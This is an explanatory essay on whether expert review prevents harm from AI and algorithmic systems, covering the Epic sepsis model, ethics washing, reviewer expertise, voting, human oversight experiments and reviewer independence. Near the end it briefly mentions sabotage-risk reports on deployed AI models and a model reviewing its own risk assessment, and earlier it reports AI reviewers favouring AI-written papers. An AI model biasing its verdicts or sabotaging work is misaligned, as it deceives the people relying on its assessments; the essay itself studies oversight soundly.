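The flaw in the Epic sepsis model did not affect all hospitals equally. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its accuracy ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published tests. At one hospital, mortality among high-scoring patients who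 had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3 to 15.9 per cent after staff began using the model. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that the model was useless everywhere.

Repair has been slow even though a better version exists. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan test appeared, so the test cannot have prompted the project. The new version, released in 2022, uses a different kind of model and an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

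Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Its accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same health systems. The new model was still more accurate when they counted only scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

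The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to test whether the model saves lives.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test and three years after Epic released a replacement, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. If hospitals take that long to replace a model with a published flaw, checking it before installation seems much more worthwhile.

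### What a local review could have caught

A review body that read only Epic's figures would have seen an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 and might reasonably have approved the model. If it had also asked how Epic identified sepsis, it could have found the problem with billing codes without examining patient records.

A trial on the hospital's own patients would have been more conclusive. The hospital could have run the model silently, recording the scores without showing them to staff. Michigan's hospital had about 240 sepsis cases in an average month, so a one-month trial would have measured the model's accuracy to within about 0.04, easily enough to distinguish 0.63 from 0.76. Reviewers could also have counted the alerts and asked the nurses whether they had time for them.

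Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, did this with the new version before considering it for clinical use. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on the group's own patients and ran it silently at nine hospitals for more than five months in 2024. They measured its accuracy at 0.89 under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, and at 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common definitions.

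The model was also less accurate for emergency patients who were admitted to hospital than the overall figure suggested. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among those who were admitted, accuracy was only 0.75, which a hospital would need to know if it wanted the model mainly for its wards.

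Local reviews have limits too. A small hospital may not see enough cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts trial had 102 cases between them in more than five months, or about nine a month each, so a short trial there would leave a wide margin of error. Many definitions of sepsis also depend on whether staff ordered antibiotics and tests, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may not appear in the records as a missed case. And a silent trial cannot show whether alerts reduce deaths, because nobody acts on the alerts.

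Hospital reviewers in the United States are about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that since January 2025, certified record-keeping software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including its known limits, the data it learned from and how the developer validated it. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ONC, the federal health IT office, finalised a rule in October 2026 that abolishes these "model cards". ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that the rule as a whole aims to reduce the burden on developers so that they have more time for what hospitals need. Most of the rule takes effect in late December. After that, a review body that wants to know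 how a vendor defined sepsis may have to make the answer a condition of buying the tool.

### From a finding to a better outcome

The sepsis case gives less support to the other three premises. The Michigan researchers detected the problem, but hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when they published their results. They also studied real patients' scores, whereas reviewers who examine a proposal before launch often have to foresee a harm, and the case doesn't show how well they can do that.

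Some organisations still use the old version despite the findings. A hospital's own review body should be better able to change what the hospital does than a journal article, because it can report to the people who are about to decide. However, organisations sometimes ignore their reviewers' advice.

Delaying a model like the old one for a three-month silent trial would have done patients little harm, since the model gave staff so little new information. The same delay might do serious harm if a model really does find sepsis early. The review body does not know in advance which kind it has, so it has to weigh the risk of approving a bad tool against the harm of delaying a good one.

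### Would better-trained teams be enough?

If project teams miss harms because they know too little, training them might cost less than expert review. Training could also improve the hundreds of small decisions that developers make and no review body sees. Trained teams could catch problems earlier, and it is easier to change the definition of sepsis on the first day than after the model is finished. A project team that included an experienced sepsis nurse might have avoided Epic's mistake.

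Training does much less to change incentives. The people Duran and colleagues interviewed already knew about the risks but still struggled to persuade their colleagues and leaders to act. A team that has promised a launch date also has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, however well it understands the test. Someone who didn't make that promise will find it easier to say the result isn't good enough.

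The objection holds for some systems. As teams improve, reviewers find fewer serious faults, but each review costs about as much as before. Eventually the harm avoided no longer justifies the cost, and for a low-risk tool from a well-trained team, this may be true from the start. A single fault in a high-impact system, however, can do so much damage that review remains worthwhile even if it rarely finds anything.

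### Do teams take less care when someone else will check?

Review can also make the first premise truer if teams become less thorough because they expect experts to check their work.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team working alone would catch 80 of the 100 faults in its system. Reviewers then catch half of the remaining 20, for a total of 90. If the team relaxes and catches only 60, the reviewers catch half of the remaining 40, and the total is back to 80. The organisation has then paid for a review without catching any more faults than the team would have caught alone.

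When reviewers are weaker, a much smaller drop in the team's own care is enough to do harm. If reviewers catch only one in ten of the faults that reach them, the organisation is worse off than it would be without review once the team catches 77 faults instead of 80. A superficial review may therefore be worse than none, while a thorough one can still help even if the team becomes a good deal less careful.

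The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about nuclear security in 2004, warning that adding guards could make a site less secure, partly because each guard might leave the work to the others. Nobody knows how much AI teams relax when they expect a review, so an organisation should not assume that the effect is small.

Schuett and colleagues think that clear expectations and suitable incentives could reduce the problem. In practice, the organisation could require the team to finish and sign its own assessment before the reviewers begin, and refuse to accept an incomplete one. The reviewers could record which faults the team should have found, and managers could consider that record when they judge the team's work. It also helps if reviewers use different tests or data from the team, because repeating the same test on the same data will miss whatever the first run missed.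 The Michigan researchers learned more than Epic had because they used different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

### Other reasons for setting up review

Organisations set up review for several reasons, and preventing harm is often not the main one. The other reasons can all lead to a useful review body, but each creates an incentive to do something slightly different from preventing harm.

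| Motive | What the organisation wants | Where this can diverge from preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Proof that it held the review the law requires | An inspector may accept a completed form even if nobody tested the system |
| Liability | Evidence for a court that it took reasonable care | Lawyers may discourage reviewers from putting serious doubts in writing |
| Insurance | Cover, or a lower premium | An insurer loses nothing from harms that never lead to a claim |
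| Reputation | No scandals | A harm that stays hidden causes no scandal |
| Staff pressure | Engineers who don't protest or resign | Staff may care more about a weapons contract than about a dull scoring tool |
| Customer trust | Sales | The customer may be an employer or a hospital, while the harm falls on applicants or patients |
| Forestalling regulation | Lawmakers who decide that no new law is necessary | The review has to look convincing only while lawmakers are paying attention |

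Organisations usually act from several motives at once. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. It was responding to staff pressure, but its reputation was also at stake, and some of its leaders may have agreed with the protesters.

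An organisation's motive for setting up a review does not determine whether the review prevents harm. A hospital that tests a sepsis model only because its insurer insists will still discover that the model misses two-thirds of cases if the test is good, while a company with good intentions can appoint reviewers who find nothing. Motives do help predict where a review will be weak. A hospital that worries mainly about lawsuits may look closely at the alerts that could have saved a patient and pay little attention to the extra work that false alarms create for nurses.

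### Ethics washing

Some critics suspect that many ethics boards exist only to gain credit or avoid regulation, a practice they call ethics washing. The researcher Ben Wagner argued in 2018 that ethics was becoming an easy alternative to government regulation. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the group's own guidelines ethics washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, and complained that the published version had softened them into "critical concerns".

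Critics argue that a review body with no influence is worse than none. The company sells the same products it would have sold anyway, but the body's existence reassures the public and gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Respected experts also lend the company their credibility, and people who might have campaigned against a product instead comment on drafts of a policy about it.

Defenders can reply that self-interest often prevents harm. If a restaurant owner keeps the kitchen clean only for fear of a bad inspection, fewer customers still get sick. Similarly, a company that fears embarrassment has a reason to find embarrassing faults before outsiders do, and a review body created for publicity may acquire members who take the job seriously.

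This reply works best for harms that other people would notice. It hardly applies to the family deleted from the housing list, who say nothing and so cause the council no embarrassment. It also largely fails to answer the critics' point about regulation. A company's review body might prevent ten harms a year and still leave the public worse off if it delays a law that would have prevented fifty.

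Outsiders can often observe a company's decisions, though not its motives. Suppose two companies each report that their review bodies examined 40 proposals and approved 38. At the first company, 15 of the approved systems changed substantially between submission and launch, and one lost its most profitable feature. At the second, all 38 launched as proposed. Only the first company can show that review affected what it did. The second company's project teams might have been so careful that their proposals needed no changes, so an outsider should also check whether harms that the reviewers could have found appeared after launch.

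Another sign is whether reviewers see a product before the company announces it, since after that they can hardly influence the decision to build it. Other signs are whether they examine the products that earn most of the money, whether they can get the data they ask for, and whether the company gives reasons when it declines their advice. The most informative sign may be what happened to the last reviewer who objected to something important, although companies seldom publish this.

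Some popular signs are much less reliable. A company can easily recruit famous members and write a long list of principles. A record of refusals can also mislead. A company could send its reviewers a few hopeless proposals to reject, and an effective review body may refuse almost nothing because teams fix or abandon their worst ideas before submitting them. Comparing the first version of each proposal with the system that people eventually used is slower, but that record would be harder to fake.

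## What reviewers need to know

The third premise of the argument for expert review is that people outside the project team can detect enough harms in time. That depends on what they know. For this task, expertise is knowledge that helps a reviewer notice a harm the team has overlooked, or judge whether the team's evidence supports its claims. When a system ranks housing applicants, a tenant may have much more of this knowledge than a professor of computer science.

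### The kinds of knowledge a panel needs

People who know how models work can recognise when a model has learned the wrong thing. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of medical images in which 80 per cent of the cases of collapsed lung already had a chest tube in place. A model trained on these images can score well by detecting the tube and then miss untreated patients, but a lawyer or a hospital manager would see only the good score.

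Reviewers who know the field can find other faults. Hussein and colleagues also cite an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed, and so wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than white ones. A statistician could confirm that such a model predicts costs accurately and still miss the fault, because seeing it requires knowing, as someone who works with the patients does, that people who struggle to get care cost less, however ill they are.

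Reviewing AI in one field can require several kinds of expert. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, want nurses on hospital review bodies because nurses enter much of the data, know which entries are reliable, and have to deal with the alerts. They acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement adds.

A lawyer might object to adding an official to an automated decision, because this could take away applicants' right to have a person reconsider the result. EU data protection law gives people rights against significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that this rule, read literally, stops applying once an official has any part in the decision, even if the official approves whatever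 the computer recommends. European regulators say that token involvement doesn't count, but a reviewer who doesn't know the rule won't ask whether the official's role is only token.

Ethics requires different skills from law. For example, no statute settles whether a clinic may make one patient in ten wait 51 days so that the others wait only 21. Different ethical problems also require different expertise. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers who flag an ethical problem what expertise it calls for. The options on its review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), are discrimination, harmful applications, research practice, privacy and security, and legal compliance.

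People who understand how organisations behave can spot a safeguard that exists only on paper. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang et al., 2025) describes what researchers saw in about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation. One data scientist skipped the sections of a design template on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied. Most reviewers would judge the content of the finished document, but someone who has worked in such a place would ask when the team wrote it and whether anyone ran the tests.

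Affected people have first-hand knowledge of what a system does to them. Nahar and colleagues give an AI-generated example in which a maintenance program postpones repairs to a building's accessible lift in favour of busier lifts, because hardly anyone uses it. This is sensible based on the usage figures, but the one employee who depends on that lift would see the problem at once.

The healthcare publications that Hussein and colleagues reviewed generally recommend a committee of data scientists, AI developers, clinicians, experts in ethics and law, and patients. That list includes nobody chosen for knowing how organisations behave, and neither did the council's panel. One member can cover several kinds of knowledge, but someone should check which kinds are missing.

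### Is lived experience expertise?

The council might have put a tenant on its panel because the tenant knows things the other members don't, or because tenants are entitled to a say in how the council allocates homes. People who favour including those with "lived experience" often give both reasons, but the two reasons have different consequences.

The best-known case for treating experience as expertise comes from sheep farming. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive caesium fell on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. Government scientists expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but they based this on how caesium behaves in clay soils, and the hills are peaty. The last restrictions ended in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also ignored what farmers knew. When the scientists penned sheep in small plots for an experiment,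 farmers warned that animals used to open hillsides would lose condition, and the scientists eventually abandoned the experiment. Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that the farmers were experts without certificates. They did not extend this argument to the general public, because the farmers' knowledge came from years of practice.

People can have a claim to be represented in a review without having special knowledge. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the public. On average, the experts valued AI that understands and empathises with emotions positively (13 per cent), while the public valued it negatively (minus 15 per cent). The two groups almost agreed about AI that controls which messages people receive, at minus 40 and minus 41 per cent. More information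 might narrow the gap about emotions, but part of it may reflect what people want from life, and experts can't supply the public's wishes through further study.

If the tenant is there as an expert, the council should choose whoever knows most and check what that person says against the records, as it would with the statistician. If the tenant is there as a representative, other tenants should have some say in the choice, and the tenant may object to the tool without presenting new facts. An organisation that treats the tenant only as an expert can accept the information and ignore the objection, while one that treats the tenant only as a representative may let one person stand in for 6,000 households.

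Both claims seem sound, but one seat on a panel can't satisfy both. The tenant had spent three years on the list but did not spot the problem for someone who had just fled from another town, whereas a social worker did. First-hand knowledge is a good reason to invite particular people onto the panel, but a claim to a say requires broader involvement, such as Amsterdam's consultation of welfare recipients.

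### Why several reviewers find more than one

Suppose a system has 100 hazards and each of five reviewers spots 30 of them. If they spot hazards independently, each reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of missing any given hazard, and the chance that all five miss it is 17 per cent (0.7⁵). Together they find about 83.

Now suppose that none of the five reviewers can spot 40 of the hazards, perhaps because they all trained in the same subject. Each reviewer still finds 30, which is now half of the 60 they can spot. The chance that all five miss any one of those 60 is about 3 per cent, so the panel finds about 58 of them and none of the other 40. The panel's total has fallen from 83 to 58, although each reviewer's own record is unchanged.

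A sixth reviewer with the same background would add about one hazard. A newcomer who could see only the 40 hidden hazards, and spotted 30 per cent of them, would find 12 and bring the total to about 70, despite looking like the worst reviewer on the panel if judged alone.

In *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022), online workers with no special training read short descriptions of algorithms that US governments used and explained whether each could harm society. The researchers sorted the answers into 21 topics. On average, one worker raised 3 topics per algorithm, two together raised 5, three raised 6.5, four raised 7.8 and five raised 8.7. Some of the concerns were quite perceptive. For example, workers pointed out that if a tool for selecting factories to inspect led to an unnecessary closure, employees could lose their jobs and health insurance.

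These figures count topics, including general approval as well as specific concerns, and the researchers did not test whether the concerns were justified. The workers also missed whole categories of harm, such as the difficulty of understanding how an algorithm reaches its results. Barnett and Diakopoulos attribute that gap to the workers' lack of technical knowledge, so adding more workers like them would probably not have closed it.

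### When a majority vote helps

A panel that looks for hazards should keep every plausible one, even if only one member noticed it. If five reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of spotting any given hazard, together they will spot about 83 out of 100 hazards on average. If they listed only the hazards that at least three of them had spotted, they would keep about 16.

Voting is more useful when the panel has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a tool is more accurate than the officers it would assist. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with a correct answer, and that each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty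 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than one person, and its chance of being right falls as the group grows. The probability that a majority of *n* voters is right is the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*.

Reviewers who read the same vendor report aren't independent. Suppose the report misleads everyone in a quarter of cases, and in the other cases each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time. Each is then right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority behaves very differently in a large group:

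| Number of reviewers | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, all using one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 71% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 75% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

In this example, sharing the report does not harm a panel of five. But adding reviewers cannot raise the figure above 75 per cent, because they are all wrong whenever the report is wrong. Shared training has the same effect. If every reviewer had learned to trust a high accuracy score, they would all have trusted the model that detected chest tubes.

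An organisation can make its reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence to examine and having them write down their conclusions before they talk. If they talk first, a confident early speaker can lead the others to adopt the same view instead of forming their own. Discussion is still valuable afterwards, since one reviewer may know a fact that changes everyone's mind.

### How often experts agree

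Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but experts sometimes disagree about what a good answer would be. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated eight aspects of the same 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40.

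The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could be fatal. Interviews showed that they differed over how much weight to give to immediate safety, to keeping the person engaged, and to the person's culture, and that the disagreement wasn't due to carelessness. An average of their scores could describe a reply that none of them would recommend. A study of three psychiatrists can't show how common such disagreement is, and they judged isolated messages without the history they would have for a patient. But a review body that appoints one psychiatrist should know that another might have reached the opposite conclusion.

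Other studies found more agreement. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters mostly agreed on how harmful AI outputs were, and when they differed, it was usually by one step on the scale. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four raters ranked categories of harmful prompts in almost the same order but agreed less on whether particular AI responses were harmful. Agreement between pairs of raters on those responses averaged 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce. It was highest for physical harm and stereotyping and lowest for pity, at 0.09.

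Disagreement between reviewers is often a good reason to review an item again. In *DisaBench*, pairs of raters agreed that about 67 responses were harmful. A fifth rater settled 143 disputed responses and judged 57 of them harmful. An organisation that counted only the agreed cases would have missed nearly half of the harmful responses.

Experts also differ over which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds so that they could revise their answers. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, only 27 per cent included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed much more about extreme cases, reaching consensus 81 per cent of the time where the typical rating of a group's vulnerability to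 a risk was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 per cent for "moderately vulnerable". Reviewers of a single system may likewise agree easily about the worst proposals but argue at length about those in the middle.

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. Those forecasts run to 2030, so nobody can check them yet. They also concern broad classes of risk, so they don't show whether a panel can foresee what one housing tool will do to one group of applicants. An organisation could easily gather better evidence by having each reviewer record the harms they expect and how likely each one is, then comparing those predictions a year later with what happened.

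### Overseeing one decision at a time

Much of the evidence about human oversight of AI concerns people who check individual outputs, which is a different job from reviewing a whole system.

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies call for, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

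In one example of the first flaw, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. People also make mistakes when they reject a computer's advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. The second flaw affects who gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet police leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

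Some evidence is more encouraging. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors. Experiments suggest that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's advice, as the council's housing officers did. Green doubts that training and better design can fully solve the problem, because organisations tend to adopt algorithms that predict better than people and then ask those people to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

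Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human checks work, and to get approval through a public, democratic process before using it. This is close to expert oversight but also involves the public. Green has far more evidence that output checks fail than that this alternative would succeed. Reviewers can also trust a vendor's figures too much, although they have time to ask for other figures.

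The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested output checks directly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to recommend applicants. The discriminatory kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both.

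Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the discriminatory one. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who performed well. Those with the discriminatory AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who used the discriminatory AI followed its advice just as readily as others followed the fair AI's. Neither group followed the advice closely, but it still changed the overall result. Even when the AI clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI it became a preference for men. The discriminatory AI also led them to discriminate against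 Italians.

A shift of a few percentage points is impossible to see in 12 choices, so a conscientious professional could have contributed to the discrimination without noticing. A review body can detect the shift by comparing hundreds of people's choices. Removing gender from the model did more for equal treatment than warning its users. But the fair AI did not reduce bias over nationality, because the professionals had preferences of their own. Reviewers therefore need to test the model together with the people who will use it.

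The experiment involved only a few euros per person and very brief descriptions of the applicants, so the effects in real hiring could be larger or smaller. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards and found that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that gave participants simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias, and reports that their choices reflected that bias.

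### Can AI help reviewers?

AI can suggest harms that people would not have considered. Nahar and colleagues built a system that writes surprising short stories about how a product could go wrong. They tested it with 29 people who build or manage AI products, rather than with independent reviewers. Compared with people who read more ordinary AI-written stories, those who read the surprising ones spent ten times as long looking for harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. A longer list may include harms that will never happen, but a panel can remove implausible harms more easily than it can think of missing ones.

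AI can also comment on a reviewer's work. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises a randomised trial at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which offered AI feedback on 20,000 reviews of research papers. Of the reviewers who received it, 27 per cent revised their reviews, making them longer and more informative. The same paper cites a study in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's by 31 per cent for papers in Nature journals and 39 per cent for ICLR papers, about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap with each other. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, so they can probably find more. But copies of one model would miss many of the same problems, so adding copies would help much less than adding a different kind of reviewer.

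Letting AI give the verdict is riskier. *LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation in which AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers and marked down some human-written papers about limitations. Many project teams now use AI to draft their assessments. If an AI with the same preferences then scores those assessments, it could favour polished drafts and penalise teams that admit what their systems do badly.

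## What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer who knows enough to find a fault may still have reasons to keep quiet about it. The statistician on the council's panel found that the ranking tool placed applicants who need adapted homes forty places too low. That would have been harder to report if the head of housing, who wanted the tool, also decided whether to renew the statistician's contract. People tend to call a reviewer either independent or not, but independence has at least six parts, and an outsider can check each one separately:

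| Part | What to check | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Who chooses the reviewers, for how long, and who can dismiss them | Managers pick agreeable people and drop those who object |
| Pay | Who pays them, and who decides whether the work continues | A critical report costs the reviewer the next contract |
| Reporting line | Who receives the findings first | A manager who wants the system softens the report before directors read it |
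| Past involvement | Whether they helped to design, build, sell or choose the system | They would have to criticise their own work |
| Evidence | Who chooses the files, tests and staff they see | The project team shows them only its good results |
| Publication | What they may tell outsiders, and who can cut it | The public hears about approvals but not objections |

Of these, the US federal rule on high-impact AI requires only that the agency's reviewer did not help develop the system.

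A reviewer can have some parts of independence and lack others. Suppose two people could review a hospital's sepsis model. One is a hospital statistician who had no part in buying the model and can open any patient record, but who depends on the hospital for a salary and is not allowed to publish. The other is a professor with a permanent post in another city who can publish anything, but who sees only the results the vendor selects. The statistician is more likely than the professor to find a fault but less free to announce it. The hospital could use both and let the professor choose which records the statistician pulls.

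Control over the evidence may be the easiest part of independence to overlook. If a fault affects 2 per cent of a council's housing files and a reviewer draws 200 files at random, the chance of missing the fault is less than 2 per cent (0.98²⁰⁰). If the project team picks the 200 files, they may include no faulty ones. This can happen even if the team is honest, because people naturally send files that are complete and tidy.

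The best evidence on pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire private auditors, and each factory chose and paid its own. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system at some of these factories. Auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new one, they were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in pay.

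### Effective challenge in banks

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning criticism that gets models changed. This depended on reviewers' competence and influence as well as their independence, which affects their incentives.

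According to the supervisors, reviewers have more incentive to criticise a model when they work separately from its developers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. Competence means technical knowledge and modelling skill. Influence comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and the support of senior managers. Reviewers need incentive, competence and influence together. A junior analyst may find an error in a mortgage model and be keen to report it, but if the head of lending can ignore junior analysts, the bank will keep using the model.

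The supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers need expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing and influence to bring about change. Competence and influence remain, but independence has replaced incentives. The two differ, because a professor with no ties to a bank is independent of it but may have no reason to spend weeks looking for mistakes in its loan model. In 2011 the supervisors had treated separation from the developers as one way of giving reviewers the right incentives. The new text mentions incentives only briefly, as a possible source of conflict between the people who develop models and those who validate them.

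The supervisors now also say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure". This makes sense for a small bank with only three modellers who work closely together. But an outsider can check who reports to whom much more easily than whether a review was rigorous, so this standard may make it easier for a bank to defend weak reviews.

Banks are also under less pressure to follow the new guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied it, says supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it, although they can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It therefore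 covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that helps them apply. The supervisors plan to ask banks about their use of these newer systems.

### Insiders know more, outsiders depend less

An organisation's employee can read old emails about a system, talk to the engineers who gave up on an earlier version, and notice when a test disappears from a report, but depends on the organisation for a salary and a career. An outsider depends on it less but may see only what it chooses to show. Banks have this problem with vendors, which may refuse to hand over a model's code, data or method.

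Reviewers often become less independent of a company as they gain access to it. Companies open their files more readily to people they know, and a reviewer who spends months in a company's offices makes friends there. The field is also small, so some reviewers come from AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes leaving the company to join METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. A former employee knows where to look for problems and which answers to distrust, but may have to criticise friends or past work. METR can keep such people from reviewing anything they worked on, but if it refused to hire them, it would struggle to find staff who know how a company trains a frontier model.

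An organisation can also have internal and external reviewers assess the same material. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models to be very low. Anthropic released two reviews of the report, one by two of its own researchers and one by METR, so readers could compare them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well catch errors, but few reviewers could be less independent, because the report is about the risk from Claude models.

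### Who can dismiss the reviewers

In March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had eight outside members, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They all had careers elsewhere, so none needed Google's money or approval. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google closed the council before it had reviewed anything.

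Google had chosen every member of the council and could end it at any time, so the members' independence in other respects did not protect it. Google closed the council in response to its own staff, not to suppress a critical report, but it could have closed it just as quickly over such a report. Google might also have avoided the dispute by asking its staff about the candidates before announcing them.

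Meta gave up much more control over its Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts may stay on Facebook and Instagram. AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019) reported that under the board's charter its rulings on content would bind the company even if Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, disagreed. The company put $130 million into a separate trust that pays the board's members in 2019, and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members. The board now selects its own candidates, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling that Meta dislikes.

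A trust protects reviewers only while its money lasts. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) still described the board as Meta-funded in July, when the board published a study of how readily AI models criticise repressive governments. If only Meta is likely to refill the trust, members have some reason to worry about what Meta thinks of them, and more reason as the balance falls. Outsiders can gauge how secure such a board is by asking how many years of funding it has left.

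The trust also did not guarantee the board good information. In 2021 the board considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts and sent the company 46 questions, seven of which Facebook declined to answer. Later that year journalists published leaked documents about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. Although its members had secure posts and real authority, the board learned important facts about the programme from the press, and it then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

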